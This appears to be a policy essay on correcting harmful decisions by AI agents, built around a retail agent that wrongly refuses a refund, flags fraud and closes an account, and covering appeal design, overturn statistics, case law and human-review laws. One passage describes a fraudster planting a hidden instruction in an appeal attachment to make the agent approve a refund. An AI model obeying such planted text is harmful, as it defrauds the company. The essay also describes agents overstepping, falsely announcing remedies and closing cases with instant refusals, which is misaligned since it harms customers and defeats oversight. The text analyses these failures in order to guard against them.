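*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. That count includes mechanisms for correcting an agent's stored memory, repairing a half-finished job and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Mechanisms for reversing outside effects are rarer still. Correcting memory also matters, because if the retailer's agent has this customer in its notes as a fraudster, it may refuse her next return even after the retailer has repaired everything else.

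### Repairing the refund case

The agent made four changes in under a minute. The table shows how the retailer could repair each one and what would have happened if its software had held that change for 24 hours.

| Effect | Repair | What a 24-hour delay would have saved | What the delay would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund refused | Pay the €140, late | The wrongful refusal, if someone spotted the error | Another day's wait for a customer whose refund is due |
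| Fraud flag shared | Delete the flag, tell the payment company, and get confirmation that it has reversed any action of its own | The payment company would never have seen the flag | A real fraudster has another day before other businesses can react |
| Account closed | Reopen it, and restore any orders or credit that the closure cancelled | The customer would not have been locked out | A real fraudster can place another order |
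| Email sent | Send a correction that withdraws the accusation | Nobody would have accused her | She learns of the problem a day later |

The retailer should withdraw the flag first, because the payment company may still be acting on it. The account and the refund come next, and the email should go last. In strict reverse order, the email would go first and tell the customer that everything was fixed before it was.

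Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong and whether anyone finds out in time. Let p be the share of fraud suspicions that are wrong, q the chance that someone discovers such an error within the day, H the harm this prevents, and C the cost of giving a real fraudster an extra day. The delay pays off if:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose one suspicion in ten is wrong, half of those errors are discovered within the day, and each one caught avoids €200 of harm. The left side is then €10, so the delay is worthwhile if the extra day costs less than about €11 per real fraudster. The retailer could keep that cost low by blocking further refunds during the delay while leaving the account open. If nobody looks at the case, q is zero and the delay only adds costs.

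Holding back all four changes could produce that result. The customer has the postal receipt and knows she kept the coat, but she wouldn't know anything was wrong. The retailer should hold the refusal, the flag and the closure, and send her a different email at once: "Your parcel weighed 1.7 kg and we expected 3.2 kg. Did you keep anything from the order?" She may not read it within 24 hours, so the delay should be long enough for her to reply, perhaps several days. If she answers that she kept the coat, the retailer can pay her before the payment company receives anything.

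## How affected people can appeal

A retailer that asks about the coat before it acts may avoid an appeal. In the original refund case nobody asked, so the customer's only option is to appeal. She needs the retailer's help to appeal well, because the retailer has the reasons for the decision, most of the evidence and the power to change the result.

### Building in a way to object

Marco Almada argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that people should be able to challenge an automated system while its builders are designing it, not just after it has decided against them. An appeal comes after the harm and usually concerns one decision, whereas a design choice about data or rules affects everyone the system makes decisions about. If the retailer had consulted a few customers while setting up its agent, one of them might have asked what happens when someone keeps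 part of an order.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports Almada's view that putting a person at the end of the process gives little protection if that person can't change the result or sees only what the machine saw. Almada and others propose, as one safeguard, a second automated system, run by a different organisation, that checks decisions and passes disagreements to a person.

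Alfrink and colleagues built a design framework from Almada's proposals and those in 18 other publications. It has four groups of actors: the developers, the people who control the system (operators and overseers), the people the system makes decisions about, and third parties such as consumer groups and regulators. Five system features connect these groups.

| Feature | Who uses it | What it could be in the refund case |
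|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers install them | Software blocks any fraud flag that rests on the weight of a partial return |
| Interactive control | Overseers, and sometimes affected people | The customer adds a note that she kept the coat, and the team lead corrects the expected weight |
| Explanations | Affected people and overseers | The email gives both weights and the rule that the agent applied |
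| Requests for human review | Affected people, or third parties acting for them | The customer or a consumer group asks for a person to reconsider |
| Tools for scrutiny | Affected people and third parties | The retailer publishes how many customers it flags and how many flags it withdraws |

The framework adds six practices for the organisation. Before development, the organisation should assess possible harms and set limits. During design, it should let affected people argue about the data and rules. It should test the system before launch, monitor it afterwards, train the people who run it or are subject to it, and accept outside oversight throughout. Monitoring would probably have helped the retailer most, since Alfrink and colleagues want appeals to feed back into the system as evidence of faults.

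The framework is presented as preliminary, and many of the publications it draws on include no tests of their proposals. It also assumes that a person has plenty of time to intervene. The retailer's agent acts too fast for that, so correcting its decisions depends more on appeals.

### An explanation is not an appeal

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about the difference between explaining a decision and contesting it. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming something an organisation or a citizen could do, such as "Requesting new decisions". They often put the cards about explanation in one pile, but they split those about contestation into several, with names like "appeals procedure", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". The experts understood contestation as a set of different routes, and many knew the court routes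 far better than the others.

Two kinds of explanation came out of the interviews. A descriptive explanation shows how the agent reached its decision, in this case by comparing the parcel's weight of 1.7 kg with the order's weight of 3.2 kg. A normative explanation gives the rule and the reason for it, which here is that the retailer closes accounts when it believes a customer has sent back an empty box. She needs the weights to point out the coat, and the rule to object that one light parcel is a poor reason to close an account. That objection would be fair even if the agent had calculated correctly.

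Schmude and colleagues distinguish individual challenges from collective ones, and court action from routes such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Experts in their study discussed a fictional claimant flagged by a real French system that selects households for welfare-fraud investigations. One expert thought that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that counted against people like her. If the agency had followed its own rules, an individual appeal would only confirm that it had done so. People in her position would have to challenge the rules together.

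*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanation, which helps someone understand a decision, from contestability, which lets them change that decision or the way the system makes later ones. It isn't clear that explanations lead people to contest decisions. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which explanations alone didn't prompt people to question the process, and another in which people did challenge the system after seeing what would have changed the result.

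Some of the experts feared that an agency offering proper explanations and appeals would receive more requests than it could handle. That burden is real, but a large number of justified appeals is also an easy way for an organisation to learn that something is wrong.

### What people say they want

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists and so might face a decision made with AI. Each read a mock letter from their own city saying that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and that they could be fined up to €21,750. The letter mentioned an AI system and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Amsterdam had designed such a system but hadn't put it into use.

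All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them. The researchers then showed them a typical technical explanation, a list of factors with scores such as "Street code +3.87", which was little use to them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. A landlord can't learn from a street's score whether a licence has expired or a neighbour has reported the wrong flat.

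Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information in an objection. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the choice of data and the development process. An organisation can serve both groups by putting the concrete reason for the decision first and the technical material at the end, as one participant suggested.

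Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought a person could handle unclear situations and an AI couldn't change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions on their behalf. They would mostly deal with their own case alone, but some would challenge the system itself only if they were joined by others who had received the same letter.

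They resented having to prove their innocence, which is especially hard for someone who never rented out the home. A few wanted compensation for the time this would take. One proposed that the city contact people to discuss its reasons before sending any warning, and stop the system from flagging the same person again after a false alarm. For the retailer, this would mean asking about the coat first.

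The interviews can't show how people behave in a real dispute, and landlords have more money and more experience with paperwork than many people who face automated decisions. But the preference for human review is widespread. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI and found that most respondents wanted the same appeal process as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review.

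### From notice to reasons

Before she can appeal, the customer needs to know that the retailer has made a decision about her, that software made it, and how to object. Organisations often don't explain how to object. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes research by Myers West on 230 people who had appealed against social media platforms' decisions. Users reported that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. The retailer's email tells the customer even less, because it doesn't mention the fraud flag.

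If an agent also answers appeals, the reply needs the same notice. If the customer writes in and gets a refusal signed "Anna, Customer Care", she will assume that a person has already looked at her case and will have no reason to ask for one.

A useful email would next give the reasons: "Our automated system refused your refund because your parcel weighed 1.7 kg and your whole order weighed 3.2 kg. It also reported you to our payment company for suspected fraud and closed your account." She would quickly spot the mistake. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that an explanation should also say what an appeal needs to clarify, so the email could add: "If you kept anything from the order, tell us what."

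The software should copy these reasons from the decision record, and not leave the agent that handles appeals to compose them afterwards.

Retailers will worry that disclosing a fraud check helps fraudsters, and in this case it would, because someone who knows the box is weighed can put a brick in it. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting a trusted third party see information that a company has good reason to keep secret. More simply, the retailer can say that the weight was wrong without disclosing its tolerances.

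### Grounds and evidence

Even if the customer knows the reasons for the decision, she may not know what she is allowed to dispute. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, asks whether people can challenge the data, whether they can challenge the use of an algorithm at all, and on what grounds they can object if the software worked as its makers intended. Many appeal forms are designed only for errors in the data. In the refund case, both weights were right and only the comparison was wrong, so she would have no box to tick on a form that offers only "my information is incorrect".

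A person affected by an agent's decision should be able to dispute the facts, what the agent inferred from them, the rule it applied, and the size of the penalty. An agent that sorts complaints into fixed categories narrows these grounds for appeal, even if nobody intended that. For example, it might file a customer's complaint that says "I kept the coat" under "missing item" and ask her to send the coat back.

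She then needs a way to add evidence, though evidence can also hurt her case. Her postal receipt gives a weight of 1.7 kg, the same as the agent found. An agent that repeats the comparison with 3.2 kg would take the receipt as further proof that the box was half empty. A person would be more likely to wonder why a fraudster would send in evidence against herself, and to ask her.

Letting an agent read the evidence also creates a security problem, since anyone who files an appeal can send it text. A fraudster could attach a document containing a hidden instruction to approve the refund. The retailer can limit the damage by capping what the agent may pay out. Treating every attachment as suspicious wouldn't work, because honest customers send attachments too.

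Some people cannot appeal without help. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends that systems offer to put applicants in touch with someone who can help, rather than just print a phone number. It also suggests that an algorithm should request more information in borderline cases before refusing anyone, which could make some appeals unnecessary.

### Suspending the effect and finding a reviewer

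The original decision keeps harming the customer during the appeal unless the retailer suspends it. The retailer could immediately reopen the account but withhold further refunds, and mark the fraud flag "disputed" so that the payment company knows not to rely on it. Ordinary software should do this automatically when the customer files the appeal, because it requires no judgement. If the retailer leaves it to an agent that can only send messages, the customer will get an apology but the flag will remain, because the agent can't change it.

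The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the decision. Under the arrangement proposed earlier, the team lead approves every fraud flag, so a colleague has to hear appeals. To meet Almada's objection, that colleague must have the authority to change the result and be able to open the product page and phone the customer.

Sarra, whose work Alfrink and colleagues discuss, argued in 2020 that responses to a challenge cannot be fully automated, which would rule out leaving the review entirely to another agent. On this view, contesting a decision means exchanging arguments about it, and a computer can show how it reached a result but not why the result is right. The claim about computers is now dated, because a language model can discuss the purpose of a returns policy at length and respond to objections.

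The stronger objection to having a second copy of the model review an appeal is that both copies can make the same mistake. If the second copy also reads the first agent's conclusion, its review starts from the accusation. An independent check by a system from a different supplier would be more useful, and is close to the safeguard that Almada and others proposed. But some appeals challenge the retailer's rule itself, and even an independent system has no authority to decide that the rule is too harsh.

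A sensible compromise is to let an agent grant an appeal, within a spending limit, but never refuse one. Customers with an obvious case get their money quickly, and a person reads the rest. This is workable for the retailer, which has 20 fraud suspicions a day, because a person could read every appeal even if all 20 customers objected. A platform with millions of appeals would have to reserve its people for the decisions that do most harm, such as closing an account.

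### Deadline, remedy and similar cases

An appeal has two time limits, one for the customer to file it and one for the company to decide it. The customer's has to be long enough for her to discover the harm. A customer flagged for fraud may find out only when another shop declines her card weeks later. The company's limit should depend on the urgency. In 2025, US rules did this for original requests rather than appeals, giving health insurers in the government-backed Medicare Advantage programme 14 days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

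An AI agent can meet any deadline for answering an appeal by replying within a second. If it refuses the appeal, the company can record the case as closed on time, and the customer's time limit for taking the next step may already have started. The company's deadline should therefore apply to the human decision, not the agent's first reply.

If the appeal succeeds, the person who appealed should get a new decision, a reversal of the old one's effects, and perhaps compensation. An agent can fail here by announcing a remedy it cannot deliver. The software should send the message "Your account is now open" only after checking that the account is open and that the payment company has withdrawn its flag.

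The last step is to help people who never appealed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcome. Once the retailer knows about the coat, it should search its decision records for every customer who returned part of an order and was accused of fraud, and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals. An agent that treats each appeal as a new conversation could grant 50 of them in a month without telling anyone that all 50 had the same cause, so someone has to count the reasons for successful appeals. Publishing them, as some of the researchers in Alfrink and colleagues' review suggest, would also help customers discover that others have had the same problem.

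### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can't easily avoid responsibility for information its software gives a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page stating this policy.

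Moffatt had kept a screenshot and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot had provided. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of it was right and another wrong. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

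The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and the chatbot only gave wrong information and took no action. Still, the reasoning applies naturally to an agent that answers appeals. If the agent tells a customer that her refund will arrive on Friday, the retailer should expect to have to pay it. The screenshot also mattered in the case. A customer who has lost her account may have lost the chat history stored in it, so the retailer should email her a copy of every exchange.

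### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Insurers often require doctors to get their approval, known as prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. In 2024 these insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000) and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals (about 380,000) at least in part.

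The insurers differ widely in how often people appeal and how often they succeed. People appealed against 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Appeals succeeded 51.0% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers six companies, leaves out urgent requests and weights each company by its membership. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so readers can't calculate from these reports what share of refusals people challenged in 2025.

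In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users can complain to the platform and also turn to an independent body. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

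Far fewer disputes reach the independent bodies. The Agence Europe journalist Stieffatre puts the number for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok at just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025, with 52% decided against the platform. The numbers are growing fast. Appeals Centre Europe, which publishes a *Transparency Report* (2026), is a Dublin-based body that accepts disputes about content removed or accounts suspended in the previous six months. Euronews (2026) reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Only somewhat more than half were eligible. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that a body may reject a dispute for several reasons, including that the subject is outside its competence.

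| Where people appealed | Period | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, six largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 67% |
| Traditional Medicare, first appeal | 2022 | 28.7% |
| EU platforms' own complaint systems | To February 2026 | About 30% |
| EU out-of-court bodies | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could review the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |

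The Centre also hears from people who reported a post that the platform then left up. It sided with them in 63% of these cases, and in 70% of the 1,400 that concerned hate speech. These users are appealing against a decision not to act. AI agents make such decisions too, and if an agent closes a customer's complaint without acting on it, that customer has as much reason to appeal as someone whose account was closed.

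These totals don't show how often appeals against decisions made by software succeed. The Medicare figures don't record which refusals software made or influenced. KFF thinks AI partly explains why the typical request gets an answer within about a day, but those fast answers could be approvals rather than refusals. The platform totals also mix decisions by software with decisions by people. The figures describe appeals in systems that use a lot of automation, but they don't show whether an AI agent's refusals are better or worse than a clerk's.

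### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. The 81% rate for Medicare Advantage insurers doesn't measure how many of all their refusals were wrong, because it leaves out the refusals that nobody appealed.

Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and o the share of those appeals that succeed, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. The refusals that reviewers overturned were wrong, and they make up a × o of the total. The refusals that reviewers upheld were right, and they make up a × (1 − o). The rest could be anything. If all of them were right, the error rate would be a × o. If all of them were wrong, it would be everything except the upheld refusals. So:

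a × o ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − a × (1 − o)

If 11.5% of refusals are appealed and 81% of those appeals succeed, the error rate among all refusals lies between 9% and 98%. For Kaiser, which had the lowest overturn rate, the range is 0.8% to 99.2%. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Kaiser refuses more accurately than Centene.

People don't appeal at random, so appealed and unchallenged refusals may have different error rates, and it's hard to say which is higher. People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which may make errors less common among unchallenged refusals. But the sickest patients and the least confident customers may give up even when they are right.

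Even the lower figure depends on the assumption about reviewers. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has now sent a missing document. The patient should have had the treatment from the start, but the first decision may have been reasonable given the papers available. If half of the successful appeals were like this, the share of refusals known to be wrong on the original papers would drop from about 9% to under 5%. The distinction matters for an AI agent because missing documents can be addressed by improving how information is requested, while bad inferences require improving the agent itself.

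Procedure can also raise the overturn rate. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, government inspectors suggested that this encourages insurers to review cases more carefully the first time. At Appeals Centre Europe, users won more than three quarters of the early decisions, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that about two thirds of those wins were default decisions, which the Centre issues when a platform doesn't supply the content it needs. Users won roughly half of the cases that the Centre examined, assuming that it examined all the ones they lost. The Centre has since left defaults out of its main figure of 59%, although platforms still rarely supply the content in disputes over suspended accounts.

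In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over its program nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the program to override doctors and cut off care, while knowing it had an error rate of 90%. They base this figure on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, and allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

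Taken at face value, the complaint's numbers are consistent with an error rate anywhere between 0.2% and 99.98%. The alleged rate of appeals is more damning. If it is correct, an insurer could wrongly refuse almost anyone and rarely face an appeal.

Success rates also make a poor target. Moreira and colleagues propose a formula for scoring how contestable a system is, and one of its terms is the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often. Using this group is a good idea, because it stops a company from scoring well just because customers with lawyers win their challenges. But a company could still raise this rate by wrongly refusing more people and then reversing the refusals when they complain.

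The only way to narrow the range much is to check some of the refusals that nobody appealed, chosen at random. If a share r of those turn out to be wrong, then:

error rate = a × o + (1 − a) × r

Suppose the retailer's agent accuses customers of fraud 600 times in a month. Thirty customers appeal and 27 win. The error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%, because the other 570 accusations could all be right or all be wrong. The retailer then picks 100 of those 570 cases at random, and a reviewer finds that 12 were wrong. The estimated error rate is now 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.12, or about 16%. With a sample of this size, the true rate probably lies between 11% and 23%.

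The reviewer can't do this from the file alone, because customers who didn't appeal never mentioned their coats. She has to look up what each customer was returning, and sometimes ask them. This would take a few days, and the retailer would then owe refunds and apologies to roughly 68 people who hadn't complained.

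## What the law requires of human review and override

So far, the retailer has chosen to review its agent's work and hear appeals. Several laws require organisations to do both, and in practice complying with each law means building controls and employing people. Most of these laws apply only to certain subjects, such as loans, jobs or health care, and don't usually cover a refund for a pair of boots.

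### The right to reach a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the widest reach. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It therefore needs staff who can read an objection and change the result, normally within the GDPR's one-month limit for answering requests. Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime.

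The refund customer has a good case under this article. No person took part in any of the three decisions, and a fraud report to a payment company could affect her well beyond one shop. The retailer would have to argue that its contract with her made automation necessary, which would be difficult because its staff used to judge returns.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed the applicant anything under Article 22, because the lender could say that its employee had made the decision and SCHUFA could say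 that it had made none. The Court also read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

This reasoning could cover the fraud flag. If the payment company routinely blocks anyone the retailer flags, the flag may count as the decision, even if a clerk at the payment company does the blocking.

A 2025 ruling on the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria addressed what explanation people are owed after an automated decision. A phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to learn, in terms they can understand, which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data, so that they can contest the result. Providing only a formula isn't sufficient, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome may be. A company that claims a trade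 secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. Under this ruling, the retailer would probably have to tell its customer about the two weights.

### When adding a reviewer removes a right

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives companies an incentive to add token human review. Suppose the retailer hires someone to click "approve" on every refusal the agent proposes. The refusals stay the same, but the retailer can now argue that they aren't solely automated and so fall outside Article 22. If the argument succeeds, the customer loses her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

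European data protection authorities warn in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They say a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

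The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations, without a new Act.

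California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement in more detail. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules do not cover the software. Otherwise, if the decision concerns finance, housing, education, work or health care, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request, and let them opt out of automation.

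A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. According to National Law Review, that person must consider whatever the consumer submits. Other exceptions include one for some hiring and admissions software. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

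By contrast, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies whenever software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who mostly interviews the applicants that an AI tool ranked highest. The law may apply even though the manager makes the final choice, because the ranking shaped that choice.

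The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked Colorado to exempt decisions in which a person reviews the output and exercises independent judgement, even if that person nearly always agrees with the software. It argues that the test should be whether the reviewer can override the output in practice, rather than how often they do. The Chamber is right that frequent agreement proves little, since the tool may usually be correct.

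The power to override a decision proves little, since a company can grant it in a job description and then leave no time to use it. A lender's employee who clears 600 refusals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If she understands the scores, glances at every file and has full authority to change the result, the lender could claim to pass California's test. To dispute that claim, a regulator would need a record of what she opened and for how long.

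Colorado's October draft of its detailed rules listed better evidence for a company claiming that software had only a trivial influence on a decision. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the company could show that the decision-maker had independently analysed substantial primary evidence, or had reached a result that differed from the output. It would count against the company if it told staff in internal guidance to treat the output as authoritative, or if the software used data that no person could reasonably check. An agent with a log of several thousand words might well fail on the last point.

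These are sensible questions, but a customer can't answer them from outside the company. It is safer to give people the right to a review whether or not an employee was involved in the decision, as Colorado's law does, so that a company can't avoid reviews by appointing a nominal reviewer.

### What Colorado's right to review is worth

If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language, explain the software's role in it and tell the person about their rights. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review" by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained and must know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The company must keep records for at least three years.

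The right has a large exception, because the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules adopted on 19 November direct companies to consider possible harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

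Enforcement looks weak for now. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a person wrongly denied a review can't sue under it. Barnes & Thornburg note that until the end of 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay enforcement further. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask a federal court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The state has said it plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, as quoted in Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

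### Equipping and protecting the overseer

The EU's AI Act starts from the software and the people who watch it. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that an overseer can do the following:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
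- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These largely match Passi and Singh's four conditions for oversight. Under the Act, oversight should also suit the system's degree of autonomy, so an agent should need stronger controls than a scoring tool.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but no right to a new decision. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so an employee's involvement doesn't remove the right to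 an explanation.

An overseer can't rely on Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter.

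The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. A platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for overriding one. None of the other laws described here gives overseers this protection, although Colorado's October draft would have protected reviewers from steering and retaliation. An override can cost a company money or embarrass a manager, so overseers without this protection may not use their authority.

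Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, and then request a review. The platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't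 published a draft in late November. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for implementing a different directive late.

A courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed. New national laws may not help everyone either. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as an opportunity to weaken other labour protections.

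Since July 2026, Arizona has also required a medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorisation before a health insurer can refuse it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software. Insurers can still automate approvals, much like the earlier proposal that an agent may grant an appeal but never refuse one. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a director with a long queue and a persuasive summary may still accept whatever the software recommends.

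### What each law would do for the refund customer

| Law | What someone must build or staff | Status, 5 December 2026 | Would it help her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who can hear an objection and change the decision | In force | Probably, in the EU |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The same, plus notice of the decision | In force | Probably, in the UK |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override and stop controls; competent overseers with authority | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No; retail refunds aren't on the high-risk list |
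| Platform Work Directive | Protected overseers; a written reply within two weeks | National law in only a few countries | No; it covers workers |
| California's rules | An opt-out or a human appeal | From 1 January 2027 | Probably not; a refund isn't a listed subject |
| Colorado's act | Notice within 30 days; human review where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold | No; it omits retail and excludes fraud prevention |
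| Arizona's law | A medical director who reviews each refusal | In force | No; it covers health insurance |

Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention keeps useful details from fraudsters, but it would also leave a customer falsely accused of fraud without a review, even if her bank made the accusation.

### Where an agent doesn't fit

These laws are mostly written for software that produces one result, which a person or company then uses to make one decision. With an agent, the harmful step may come well before that decision. Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or route information. Suppose an insurer's agent summarises a claim for a human assessor and leaves out a receipt, so the assessor refuses the claim. The summary determines the result even though it contains no score or recommendation. The law would cover an agent that also recommends an outcome, so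 an insurer might use a separate summarising tool to stay outside it.

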